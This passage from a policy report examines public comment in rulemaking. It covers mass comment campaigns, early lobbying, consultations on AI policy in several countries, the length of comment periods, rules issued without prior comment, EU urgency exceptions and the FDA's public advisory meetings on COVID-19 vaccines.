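Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* examined 1,244 such campaigns at the EPA. The average campaign produced 10,487 submissions, but the median was 408, and two campaigns exceeded 500,000. Agencies tend to ignore statements of preference and concentrate on comments with data or detailed arguments, though the paper found that campaigns got some attention from the EPA.

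The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord used plagiarism-detection methods to match millions of comments to the groups that organized them. In *Public Pressure*, he found that most campaigns came from public interest groups, particularly a few large national organizations. Businesses also run comment campaigns. Webb (2025), in *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*, reported that Energy Citizens, a group funded by the American Petroleum Institute, had helped hundreds of people write and rehearse comments favoring the oil industry.

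The effect of these campaigns is hard to measure because groups may choose to run them where they already expect to win. In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord found that coalitions did better when more members of Congress supported them. Large campaigns and congressional support often went together, so the campaigns may work mainly by getting legislators to press the agency. This route is harder for public interest groups, which run most of the campaigns, because legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions.

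In *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Judge-Lord also tracked the demands of people living near pollution and other hazards across a random sample of 182 rulemakings. Local community groups and tribal governments were among those least likely to get the changes they asked for. Substantive change was more likely when public interest lawyers raised concerns about environmental justice. Agencies were also more likely to discuss these concerns in their published explanations when commenters raised them, which is some improvement but doesn't by itself reduce pollution.

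Agencies may also care how varied a coalition is. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar says she found that agencies are especially likely to change rules when comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organizations. A tenants' union and an engineering society that agree on a problem may be more convincing together than either would be alone.

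Most individuals who comment repeat somebody else's words. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* analyzed 52,715 comments on five Biden administration climate and energy rules, which covered electricity transmission, gas projects, furnaces, washing machines and highway emissions. Individuals sent 98% of the comments. Most were anonymous, and the overwhelming majority came from mass campaigns. Holm and Goodwin later counted 88,925 comments on the same five rules and found that most individuals had copied one of fewer than ten templates. Neither analysis measured whether the comments changed the rules.

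One of the comments began with a paragraph by a retired man, who had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, about how traffic and drivers' behavior since the pandemic had made cycling harder. The rest was a form letter. Holm and Goodwin argue that campaigns lose this kind of personal knowledge when they steer people toward imitating technical arguments. That seems right, but the form letter may also be the reason he commented. AI can now give each supporter a differently worded letter, which would make the copying harder to notice without adding any personal knowledge.

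### What happens before the comment period

By the time the public sees a proposal, the agency may have been discussing it with companies for years. Wagner and colleagues found that the EPA's chemical-testing rules drew an average of 28 recorded contacts with outsiders before the proposal and only eight comments during the comment period. Public interest groups made up 4% of the early participants. For a set of EPA rules on toxic air pollution, industry contacted the agency an average of 84 times per rule before the proposal, while public interest groups were largely absent.

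Companies have good reasons to start lobbying early, when the text is still easy to change and officials often need technical information that only the companies have. A lobbyist in a private meeting can also find out what worries an official and come back with an answer, while someone who sends a written comment may get no reply until the final rule. Many departments restrict or record private contacts after they publish a proposal, but usually not before.

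In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (2011), Susan Webb Yackee tested whether these private conversations affect agency decisions. She studied 19 rules from seven transportation agencies, using government documents and a telephone survey of 133 interested parties. Private contacts sometimes influenced what the agencies proposed, even after she accounted for more public ways of taking part. She also found suggestive evidence that they helped persuade agencies to abandon some rules. All 19 rules began with an advance notice inviting early public comments, which most rules don't have. If private lobbying influenced even these rules, it may matter more for rules without that early opportunity to comment.

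Access to agency officials can be very unequal. While OSHA was considering an emergency standard for formaldehyde in the 1980s, a senior official in its health standards office met an industry lawyer every month. Union representatives asked several times for meetings but never got a response. The unions could still comment on the eventual proposal, but by then the companies had spent months explaining their side.

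Lobbying continues after the comment period. The White House reviews many important rules before agencies issue them, and Haeder and Yackee (2015) studied more than 1,500 of these rules in *Influence and the Administrative Process*. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

The FCC partly remedied early lobbying by often starting with broad questions instead of a finished draft. Of its 3,408 rules from 1990 to 2007, only 390 began with a notice that contained the text of the proposed rule. The agency then settled some issues, asked further questions about others and let participants respond to each other. This gave outsiders a chance to influence the options as well as the wording. But following several rounds takes money and patience, and critics complained that well-connected companies had better access throughout.

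### Consultations on AI

Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in Australia, the United States and Colombia had not really listened to the public about AI. None of the three consultations concerned a binding rule, so officials were under much less legal pressure to respond to comments than a US agency is during notice-and-comment. The policies that followed support much of this conclusion, but they also show that it is too harsh on Australia.

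Australia accepted submissions from June 1 to August 4, 2023, and held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. During that period, an official inquiry published its report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The report may have made people more willing to take part. In January 2024 the government published an interim response that connected public concerns to specific measures. In it, the government replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and promised a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The government gave a reasoned answer with some visible consequences, but Aaronson and Moreno placed Australia at the same level of participation as the other two countries.

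The public helped put stronger regulation on the agenda but couldn't keep it there. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI and consulted the public again. But its National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the idea of new mandatory safeguards and relied mainly on existing laws.

In the US consultation, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked in February 2024 whether the government should do anything about the most powerful open models. The notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and some respondents seemed confused by them. About 74% of the 326 comments came from individuals, many of them anonymous, and the anonymous commenters strongly favored open models. In July the NTIA recommended monitoring the risks without restricting open models for the time being.

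That was close to what many commenters wanted, but Aaronson and Moreno found nothing in the report to show how the comments had influenced it. Officials may have found the comments persuasive, or they may have reached the same view without them.

Colombia's consultation looks most like rubber-stamping. The science ministry released a draft AI roadmap two days before it opened the consultation, which lasted just over a week. It didn't attach the draft to its announcement, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after comments closed. It told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had carefully analyzed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. Six days was enough time for a small team to read the 73 responses and mark any changes it made.

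The consultation on the US AI Action Plan, a statement of the Trump administration's AI policy, was much larger. The White House's science office invited suggestions from February 6 to March 15, 2025, and received more than 10,000. The administration published the plan on July 23, less than six months after the consultation opened, which is fast by the standards of federal rulemaking. But the office had asked for ideas without offering a draft to compare with the final plan, and the administration did not publish a response to the main comments.

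Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. This is weak evidence of influence, since the White House had already announced in January that it wanted to remove barriers to AI development, and companies naturally suggested things it might like. Many writers and artists had objected to companies training AI on their work without permission, while OpenAI and Google had asked for legal protection to do so. The plan did not settle the copyright question. The White House had received about 30 times as many comments as the NTIA, but the public's influence was no easier to trace.

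### Information instead of votes

Defenders of these consultations usually argue that comments supply information and aren't votes, so the few people who comment don't have to speak for the whole country. OSHA needed only a few experts to tell it that architects don't check structural loads, and more people repeating the point would not have made it more correct. By this standard, 73 comments could be enough for Colombia's roadmap if they identified every serious problem with it, and more comments would help only if they raised a problem the others had missed.

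This is a good reply, and an encouraging one for anyone with a short deadline, because finding 20 people who understand a problem is quicker than persuading 20,000 to write. But it assumes that the people with the information will hear about the proposal and respond. Earlier studies reviewed by Wagner and colleagues suggest that about half of the rules that affect the public attract no comment from anyone outside industry and government. Most people don't read the Federal Register, and many who would be affected by a rule have no organization to read it for them.

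People who do hear about a proposal may know something important but be unable to put it in a form that an agency must answer. Holm and Goodwin point out that courts mainly hold agencies to account for ignoring technical arguments or competing interests, and much less for ignoring descriptions of life in a particular community. For example, a welfare office might plan to let software stop payments when a claimant misses a letter. If a claimant wrote that the mail in her building is always late, officials could easily treat this as a personal complaint. If a lawyer collected 50 such cases and argued that the software would wrongly cut off people entitled to benefits, the office would find it much harder not to answer. Judge-Lord's finding about public interest lawyers suggests that such help makes a difference. An agency could also provide it by paying for independent advisers or sending staff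 to interview claimants before it writes the proposal.

Better information would not settle every question, though. Experts can tell a city how often facial recognition misidentifies people, but its residents should decide how much surveillance is acceptable. The number of people who hold each view does matter for that decision, but those who submit comments are a poor sample of residents.

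## What is lost when the comment period is short or skipped?

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't set a minimum length for the comment period. Executive orders by Presidents Clinton and Obama recommended at least 60 days but didn't legally require it. *How Long Is Long Enough?* (Layne, 2025) reports that many agencies' own policies start at 30 or 60 days and allow more for technical rules.

Writing a useful comment takes time because an organization has to notice the proposal, agree on a position and perhaps pay for research. If the comment period is too short, the agency may hear only from people who were already prepared. Most experts believe this, but little research has tested it.

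### How long agencies allow

*Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations* (Balla, 2011), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), covers every notice and proposed rule that agencies published on 12 dates in 2010. These included 703 comment periods, with a median length of 32 days and a mean of 39. About a third lasted roughly 30 days, a fifth lasted 60, and a tenth lasted two weeks or less.

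Balla also interviewed 15 officials and outside experts. Several told him that agencies allow more time when a rule is expensive or controversial. He couldn't check this because he hadn't recorded how important each rule was, and he hadn't interviewed representatives of regulated companies or advocacy groups. He nevertheless recommended against a compulsory minimum comment period, since his interviewees weren't worried about short periods and a minimum might slow simple rules. However, ACUS's *Rulemaking Comments* (2011) advised agencies to allow at least 60 days for significant rules and generally 30 for others, and encouraged them to explain any shorter period.

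Later work supports what the interviewees said about expensive rules. *In the Midnight Hour* (Balla, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) examined 962 rules that the White House had reviewed around four changes of president. Economically significant rules, mostly those with an annual effect of at least $100 million, had longer comment periods than the others, and agencies were more likely to extend the period or hold a public meeting for them. The average comment period was 81 days, but this can't be compared with the 39 days in the earlier count, because the newer study covered only rules important enough for White House review and added together repeated comment periods on the same rule.

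The researchers found no sign that agencies shortened comment periods in the last months of a presidency, although they had expected agencies to cut corners then. Rules that agencies proposed early in a presidential term and finished only after the election had especially long comment periods, averaging 139 days compared with 78 for other rules.

### Do more days bring better comments?

Controversial rules tend to get both longer comment periods and more comments, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the extra days produced the comments. In the first Trump administration, for example, the EPA proposed to limit its use of scientific studies whose underlying data were not public. Critics objected that this would exclude research based on confidential patient records. The agency extended the comment period, held a hearing and later sought more comments on a revised proposal. A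 rule like that would probably have attracted many comments even in 30 days.

*Public Pressure* showed that most comments come from organized campaigns, so the total also depends heavily on which rules a few large groups choose to fight. Agencies also set the length of a comment period with some idea of what they will receive. Balla (2015), in *Political Control, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Public Commenting on Agency Regulations*, found that an agency's need for information affected how long it kept comments open. If agencies allow more time when they expect to learn more, a simple comparison of short and long periods will exaggerate how much the extra time contributes.

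The same problem affects estimates of delay. *Does Extending a Comment Period Equal Regulatory Delay?* (Batkins, 2015) discusses a study suggesting that rules with extended comment periods take longer to finish. Those rules might have taken longer even without the extensions, since people ask for extensions on difficult rules.

A better test would compare similar rules where one agency had to allow less time for a reason unrelated to the rule's content, such as a deadline set by Congress. It would also examine the information in the comments instead of counting them. Balla and colleagues did neither, and they say their analysis isn't causal. They measured the opportunity to comment but didn't determine how much difference the comments made.

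Most of the evidence that short comment periods do harm therefore comes from people who had to work with them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed 52 rules in Gary Gensler's first two and a half years as chair. His two predecessors had proposed 28 and 35. Comment periods during his first three years averaged 47 days, nearly 20% shorter than before. Layne takes these figures from a financial trade association that opposed the SEC's pace, and the industry had obvious reasons to want delay. But the SEC's own inspector general also reported that staff worried about getting less feedback because of the shorter periods.

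The staff had less to gain from complaining, so their worry deserves more weight. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce wrote in *Rat Farms and Rule Comments* (2021) that 30 days is typically too short, and that 90 may be better when an agency has many proposals open at once. Small and medium-sized investment advisers later told her they were too busy following existing rules to read the proposed ones. If firms whose business depends on the rules can't keep up, unorganized tenants or patients have little chance of doing so.

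Very short comment periods can work when the participants know the subject. In April 2010 the FCC proposed changes to the fees it charges broadcasters and telecommunications companies. It allowed eight days for comments and another seven for replies, and received nine comments and five replies. One company asked for a limit on the fees for undersea cables, Verizon and Qwest argued against it, and the FCC agreed with them. FCC officials told Balla that a reply period discourages exaggerated claims because rivals can challenge them. But these companies already paid the fees and had staff to follow the FCC. Fifteen days would be much less useful to people who had never heard of the agency.

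### What courts accept

People who think a comment period was too short can sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that judges may not invent extra procedures for agencies, so there is some dispute about how closely they can review a comment period's length, but in practice they do review it. Some courts treat 30 days as the normal minimum. Others ask whether the public had a meaningful opportunity to comment, and the answer depends on the rule.

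The SEC won one such case over a 30-day comment period that spanned Thanksgiving and Christmas. In 2020 it had adopted rules for proxy advisers, firms that tell shareholders how to vote, and in 2021 it proposed to repeal some of them. The original rules had been open for comment for 60 days and had drawn far more comments. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued. The trial judge found the SEC's haste "somewhat troubling", but upheld the period because the 2020 debate had already produced the arguments people would want to make. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Proxy Firm Rule Repeal Survives Sixth Circuit Challenge* (2024) reported that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one in September 2024. The majority noted that the Chamber couldn't identify any new argument or data it would have submitted with more time.

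The Labor Department allowed ten days for comments on its plan to suspend recent rules on temporary foreign farm workers and bring back the old ones, and it refused to consider comments on the merits of either set. In 2012 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled against the department. It found that the "exceedingly short duration" had denied people a meaningful opportunity to comment, and that the department had ignored important aspects of the problem.

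Twenty days is a big difference, but the decisions also depended on what people could have said. The SEC was returning to a subject that everyone had recently debated, and it let people comment freely. The Labor Department had ruled out comments on the most important subject. In a third case, the FCC lost after allowing 28 days for comment instead of its usual 90. The rule was of great public concern, and officials had been circulating a draft of the final version while comments were still coming in. The draft suggests that the FCC would have done little with the comments even if it had waited 90 days.

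Layne argues that the Sixth Circuit should have asked why the SEC refused to extend the comment period when there was no emergency. The dissenting judge pointed out that several commenters had wanted more time to submit data on the economic effects of the repeal. This is a strong objection because data takes longer to produce than an argument, and the 2020 debate could not have included figures on what happened afterwards.

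Layne also wants courts to consider how many related rules an agency has proposed at about the same time. Judges have sometimes done so. In 2021 a federal court in California blocked a set of changes to immigration appeals, partly because the government had proposed several connected rules separately, with short, staggered comment periods that kept anyone from working out their combined effect.

An agency can allow enough time for comment and still lose in court because it gives poor reasons. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had already rejected the SEC's repeal without deciding whether 30 days was enough. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Rescission of Notice-and-Awareness Requirements for Proxy Advisors* (2024), the judges objected that the SEC had not adequately explained why it was disregarding its own earlier findings.

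These cases suggest that a short comment period is easier to defend for a new version of a familiar AI system than for the first of its kind. When a city renews a robotaxi permit, it can draw on years of complaints and crash reports. It has no such record when it considers its first permit, and residents may need time to find out what the cars do.

### Rules without prior comment

An agency that wants to skip the comment period can invoke the good-cause exception, but it must publish its reasons with the rule. Judges tend to be stricter about skipping the period than about shortening it. They usually defer somewhat to an agency on the number of days, while the D.C. Circuit gives no deference to a claim of good cause. An agency in a hurry may therefore be legally safer allowing a few days for comment than none.

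Some agencies allow a few days for comment even when they could skip it. A Transportation Department official told Balla that comment periods as short as a week are often for actions where the department has good cause to skip comments. The week gives people a chance to say they fundamentally disagree. Anyone who doesn't follow the department will probably miss it, but a week adds very little delay and could expose a mistake that officials overlooked.

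An agency that skips prior comment has two common ways to hear from the public later. An interim final rule takes effect at once, but the agency invites comments and may revise it in response. A direct final rule is meant for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. The agency publishes it with a future effective date and withdraws it if someone submits a serious objection.

Agencies often skip prior comment. In a 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal. Many of these rules were routine, or Congress had left the agency little choice about their content. In a sample of 123 major rules, the office found that agencies had invited comments afterwards on 77 but failed to respond in about a third of those cases. When agencies did respond, they often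 improved the rule. Late comments can therefore have an effect, though agencies may have been more willing to publish a response when they already wanted to make changes.

Commenters have limited legal power once a rule is in effect. In 2017 the Trump administration issued two interim final rules that let more employers refuse, on religious or moral grounds, to cover contraception in their health plans. The administration received tens of thousands of comments and in 2018 issued final rules that were almost the same. An appeals court held that the government had not kept an open mind, but the Supreme Court rejected that test in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). It held that the government had satisfied the procedural law by giving notice, taking comments and explaining its decision before issuing the final rules. An agency can therefore make up its mind, put a rule into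 effect and complete the required steps afterwards, provided it answers the important comments.

### The AI chip rule

The Commerce Department used an interim final rule for one of the most far-reaching US decisions on AI. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips to almost every country. The rule exempted 18 close allies from most of the limits, capped sales to a large middle group and kept the existing near-ban on sales to China and other adversaries. It also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

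Because of the exemption for export controls, the department didn't have to prove good cause. The rule took effect immediately, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it, and comments were due by the same date. People could comment before the main restrictions began, but officials had left themselves no time to read the last comments and make changes first.

Export controls sometimes have to come as a surprise so that foreign buyers don't stockpile chips, but that argument is weak here because buyers had four months to place orders before compliance was required. The American chip industry complained that the administration had rushed out the rule without meaningful input. Its largest companies had at least heard about drafts and lobbied against them. Universities and small firms in the middle group of countries, which included Poland and India, had much less chance to object.

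On May 13, two days before comments were due, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Companies and foreign governments had been making these objections since January, but a new president had since taken office, which explains the change at least as well. The case is therefore poor evidence that late comments work. It does show one harm of skipping the earlier stage, since companies and governments spent four months preparing for restrictions that never took effect, and some of the objections were easy to foresee.

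An ordinary comment period would have pushed the decision past the inauguration, which may be why the department didn't hold one. Balla and colleagues found that rules finished at the end of a presidency don't generally offer fewer opportunities to comment, so this one was unusual.

### The 2025 memorandum on repeals

The next administration wanted to skip comments when removing rules. In an April 9, 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to look for regulations that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions. They were to repeal the unlawful ones without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. He argued that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when the law requires a repeal.

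This argument is convincing when a court has already struck down the rule, since no comment could bring it back. It is much less convincing when the agency itself has decided that a rule is unlawful. The Supreme Court decisions set out broad principles, and lawyers disagree about which regulations they invalidate. Commenters could help settle that disagreement. They could also tell the agency who relies on the rule and whether a narrower version would be lawful.

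In the following months, agencies often acted more cautiously. In July the Labor Department announced 63 deregulatory actions and published most of them as ordinary proposals for comment. The FCC used a direct final rule to remove obsolete requirements for telegraphs and phone booths, which is the sort of change that procedure suits.

In May the Energy Department issued a batch of direct final rules, including one that removed accessibility requirements for new buildings built with its funding. Thousands of people objected, many of them disabled, and the department postponed the change. A direct final rule is better for opponents than an interim one because the old protection stays in place while they object. But they have to notice the rule in time, and the agency decides whether an objection is serious enough to count.

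### Europe's urgent proposals

The European Commission, which drafts nearly all EU legislation, has had a similar argument about when it can skip consultation. Its "Better Regulation" guidelines normally call for an impact assessment and a 12-week public consultation on important proposals, but they allow exceptions for "political urgency" without defining it. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) examined three cases in which the Commission had used this exception. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't overrule them.

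The cases concerned agricultural subsidies, migrant smuggling and companies' duties to monitor their suppliers for environmental and human rights abuses. On November 25, 2025, Anjinho found that the Commission's handling of them, taken together, amounted to maladministration. She accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, but objected that it had defined urgency so loosely that almost anything its leaders wanted could qualify, and that it had kept poor records of why it made exceptions.

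The agricultural case had the strongest claim to urgency. Farmers were protesting across Europe in early 2024, sometimes violently, and the Commission wanted to relax environmental conditions on their subsidies. It consulted the four main farming organizations but no environmental groups, saying it wanted to hear from those directly concerned and already knew roughly what environmental groups thought. The Ombudsman saw no reason the Commission could not have consulted others in the same time. The law passed within two months of the proposal. The Commission published its evidence seven months after that, too late to inform the debate.

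In the case about companies' duties, even the Commission's own departments had less than 24 hours to comment on the draft, from Friday evening to Saturday evening. They normally get ten working days, or at least 48 hours when a draft is urgent. The Commission replied that every department had met the deadline and that it had held a technical meeting on the Saturday morning. But departments can meet a deadline without having time to check a complicated law, and the Ombudsman was not satisfied that all of them had been able to contribute properly. The Commission had no record of why the proposal could not wait until Monday.

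The Commission answered in February 2026 and gave more detail in April. It promised to record and publish its reasons for skipping steps, and to publish its evidence within three months of a proposal. It also listed factors that could make a proposal urgent, including crises, legal deadlines and "political context creating a need for urgent action". The civil society groups that had complained thought this last factor could cover anything.

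Anjinho shared some of their doubts. In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (June 23, 2026), she welcomed the promises but called the political factor too vague. She also said three months may be too slow when a law can pass in two. The Commission planned to rely mainly on a "call for evidence", which invites views before officials have settled on particular options. Anjinho thought people should also be able to comment on the options once the Commission has worked them out. She closed the cases without a further finding and said she would watch how the Commission applied its revised guidelines.

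### The amendments to the AI Act

The Commission had already used a call for evidence for its proposal to amend the AI Act. From September 16 to October 14, 2025, it invited views on a package of digital laws that also covered data, cookies and cybersecurity. It described the possible changes to the AI Act only in general terms. It published the actual proposal on November 19, six days before the Ombudsman's finding. Among other changes, the proposal would delay the rules for many high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit and policing, by up to 16 months.

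The Commission did better here than with the farm subsidies. Anyone could respond to the call, and the Commission published its supporting analysis alongside the proposal. It had also held other meetings and consultations about applying the Act. But it did not carry out a full impact assessment, and the four-week call came before the public could see the terms of the delay. A company struggling to comply could easily describe its difficulties in response to a general question, while someone whom a hiring system might wrongly reject would have found it harder to explain the effect of a delay without knowing its terms.

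People could comment on the text after November 19, when it had gone to the European Parliament and the national governments for amendment. They could still influence the law, but the Commission had already chosen the starting point for the negotiations. The deadline was real, since most of the high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and the technical standards that companies needed were late. But the Commission had known about the late standards for months and could have used some of that time to consult on two or three specific options.

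### What later comments can repair

Some losses are easy to make up later. An agency that chose the wrong threshold or overlooked a group of users can correct the rule when people point out the mistake. It can also publish the evidence and reasons it should have given earlier. Comments may even be better after a rule takes effect, because people can describe what has happened to them instead of predicting it. A benefits office that has run new software for a month can learn from claimants which letters confused them and whose payments stopped by mistake.

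Correcting a decision later does not repair all the harm it caused. An agency can repay a missed benefit, but it cannot undo an eviction that followed from it. Companies that rebuilt their products to satisfy an interim rule will not recover the cost if the regulator changes the rule. Some may then oppose a change they would have supported at the start, because they have already paid to comply and their competitors have not.

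The effects of a few decisions can't be reversed, so later comments can only help with the next case. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, but it can't retrieve copies of weights it has published. If a police department stops using facial recognition, someone jailed after a false match still doesn't get that time back.

Late comments are also a poor substitute for early ones when the question is whether to deploy a system at all. Before the decision, officials have to justify going ahead. Once they have signed contracts, trained staff and defended the system in public, opponents have to persuade them to admit a mistake. An expiry date can restore some of the pressure to justify the system. Even so, an agency with only a week for prior comment should use it to ask whether to go ahead and which harms it could not undo, and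 leave the adjustable details until the system is running.

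## How did emergency authorization of COVID-19 vaccines combine speed with public scrutiny?

In 2020 the FDA authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States three weeks after Pfizer applied. In that time the agency published its analysis of the trial, took written comments and consulted its vaccines advisory committee at a meeting anyone could watch. No law required it to hold that meeting. Members of the public got some good answers but had little visible effect on the decision, mainly because the FDA and the companies had already settled the issues the public speakers cared about most.

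### The legal test

Congress created the emergency use authorization in 2004, mainly to prepare for biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. The health secretary must first declare that an emergency justifies its use. The FDA must then conclude that:

- the disease is serious or life-threatening;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective against it;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks; and
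- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Full approval normally requires "substantial evidence" that a product works, while emergency authorization requires evidence that it "may be effective". Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who runs a consumer group, noted in *My testimony to FDA's vaccine advisory committee* that the statute doesn't define "may be effective" and that the FDA had interpreted the phrase inconsistently during the pandemic.

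For vaccines, the standards for emergency authorization and full licensing were closer than their wording suggests, because millions of healthy people would receive them. FDA officials said at the October meeting that the evidence of benefit should come very close to what they would need for a full license (*161st Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting*, 2020). The standards differed mainly in follow-up and checking. An authorization required half of the trial participants to have reached two months after their last dose. The FDA typically asks for at least six months of follow-up in a large number of people before it grants a license, and it also inspects the factory and examines what happened to nearly every participant.

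The FDA doesn't have to invite public comment on an emergency authorization, which, like a license, is a decision about one product and not a rule. It must publish its reasons but can do so after authorizing the product. Before the pandemic, it had authorized only one vaccine this way, an anthrax vaccine intended mainly for the military.

### The October guidance

President Trump wanted a vaccine by the election on November 3. FDA officials had drafted guidance on the evidence companies would need for authorization, but it stalled at the White House. Oakes (2020) recounts in *FDA's COVID-focused vaccines adcomm* that on October 6 the FDA published the substance of the guidance in its announcement of an upcoming advisory committee ("adcomm") meeting, then released the guidance itself the same day.

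In its guidance, the FDA asked for the two months of follow-up and, in general, at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group. It had already said in June that a vaccine should prevent at least 50% of cases, with a margin of error that ruled out anything below 30%.

The guidance ruled out an authorization before the election, because Pfizer's trial didn't reach the two-month mark until mid-November. The FDA took no public comments before issuing the guidance, but once the standard was public, the White House could not quietly lower it, and companies knew what they had to show. At the October hearing, AIDS activist Lynda Dee praised the agency for doing an "end run around the White House". Publishing the standard probably affected the timing of the authorization more than anything the public said afterwards.

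### From guidance to authorization

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | FDA publishes the evidence it will require | |
| October 22 | Committee discusses the standards in public | 16 |
| November 20 | Pfizer applies, and the FDA announces a meeting on the request | 29 |
| November 27 | Official notice of the meeting appears | 7 |
| December 8 | FDA publishes its review of the data | 11 |
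| December 10 | Committee votes 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention | 2 |
| December 11 | FDA authorizes the vaccine | 1 |

The FDA normally gives at least 15 days' official notice of a committee meeting. Its *Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2020) gave 13, citing the pandemic and Pfizer's recent request. The FDA had announced the date in a press release a week earlier, so people who followed the agency had 20 days to prepare.

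The deadlines favored people who had comments ready before the FDA released its review on December 8. Anyone who wanted to speak had to register by December 2, and written comments had to arrive by December 4 to reach the committee. People who read the review first could still send comments to FDA staff until the end of December 9, but the committee would not receive them.

Registered speakers, including Peter Doshi, an editor at the medical journal *The BMJ*, had two days to study the review. According to *Doshi public comments at FDA VRBPAC meeting, Dec 10, 2020*, he told the committee that carefully reviewing a large trial takes considerable time. He asked whether participants might have guessed which injection they had received and whether fever and pain medicines might have hidden some cases, questions he had not found answers to.

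The meeting probably added little delay, since FDA staff needed most of the three weeks for their own analysis. The British regulator authorized the same vaccine on December 2, nine days before the FDA, without a public meeting. Part of that gap came from the FDA's practice of reanalyzing a trial's raw data, so the meeting probably delayed authorization by less than nine days.

### What the public speakers changed

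The October meeting was the public's better chance to influence the standards. It lasted nine hours and included a public hearing, scheduled for 90 minutes, at which 24 people spoke. The first two worked for Pfizer and Moderna. Most of the others represented medical societies, universities, or patient and consumer groups. Kermit Kubitz, 73, was one of the few who spoke for himself. He had taken part in the 1954 polio vaccine trial as a child, and he wanted to know when a vaccine would let him stop wearing a mask and shop more than once a week.

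Several speakers thought two months of follow-up was too short. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI, a patient safety organization, asked for six months from every participant, and Dee asked for three to six months. Sheldon Toubman, the committee's consumer representative, said the World Health Organization required three months. Doran Fink, an FDA official, replied that two months would provide the essential safety data without withholding a vaccine that could slow the pandemic.

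The FDA kept the two-month period. At the end of the meeting, Marion Gruber, who ran its vaccines office, said she had heard that it should certainly not be any shorter. The speakers may have helped the agency resist pressure to weaken the standard, although the standard's text would not show this effect.

Granting the request for six months of follow-up would have delayed the authorization until about April 2021. Researchers at RAND and Indiana University later estimated that vaccines had prevented about 140,000 deaths in the United States by early May, so stalling that long would probably have led to many more deaths.

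Speakers also objected to the design of the trials. Doshi and two others warned that a participant with a mild cough and a positive test would count as a case, so a vaccine could pass without proof that it kept people out of the hospital. Philip Krause of the FDA answered that trials measuring severe disease might need to be almost ten times as large. He added that every known vaccine that worked against mild disease worked even better against severe disease. His reasons addressed the objection, and later experience with the vaccines supported his answer. But the companies could hardly have redesigned their trials by then. More than 25,000 people in Moderna's trial had already received both doses. Gruber said the FDA could consider the suggestions for new vaccines, but that changes would be difficult for those already in final trials.

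Requests for more diverse trials also came late. Fink said the FDA had no power to require a particular mix of participants, which disappointed several committee members because taxpayers were funding much of the work. Moderna reported that 37% of its participants came from communities of color. One company had slowed recruitment before the hearing to enroll more people from minority groups, possibly in response to outside pressure.

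The hardest question was what to do about trial participants who had received a placebo without knowing it. If the FDA authorized the vaccine, they would want it, and once they got it, researchers would lose the comparison they needed to measure long-term safety and protection. Several speakers wanted the FDA to make sure the trials continued. Lurie wanted companies to give the placebo group any vaccine that proved safe and effective.

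Pfizer had already told the FDA in writing that it would have an ethical duty to inform participants, and proposed letting eligible people in the placebo group get the vaccine. The committee preferred to keep the trials blinded for as long as feasible. In December it discussed a compromise from Dean Follmann of the National Institutes of Health, in which both groups would eventually receive the vaccine without learning whether they had first received the vaccine or the placebo. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes 162nd Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee* (2021), Pfizer said it had considered this design but the extra visits and new consent forms would be difficult. Pfizer, which ran the trial, went ahead with its own plan, and within months most of the placebo group had received the vaccine.

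The speakers had a clearer effect on the committee's discussion. Michael Nelson, an allergist, cited the testimony when he called for research on differences between women's and men's responses. Luigi Notarangelo, an immunologist, took up the Infectious Diseases Society of America's suggestion that the FDA work with the separate committee that recommends who should receive vaccines. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA, had presented its research on the views of the public and health workers. Several members said the research had convinced them that people feared a rushed, political decision. It may have represented the public better than the hearing, because participants didn't have to know about the meeting or register to speak.

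### The December meeting

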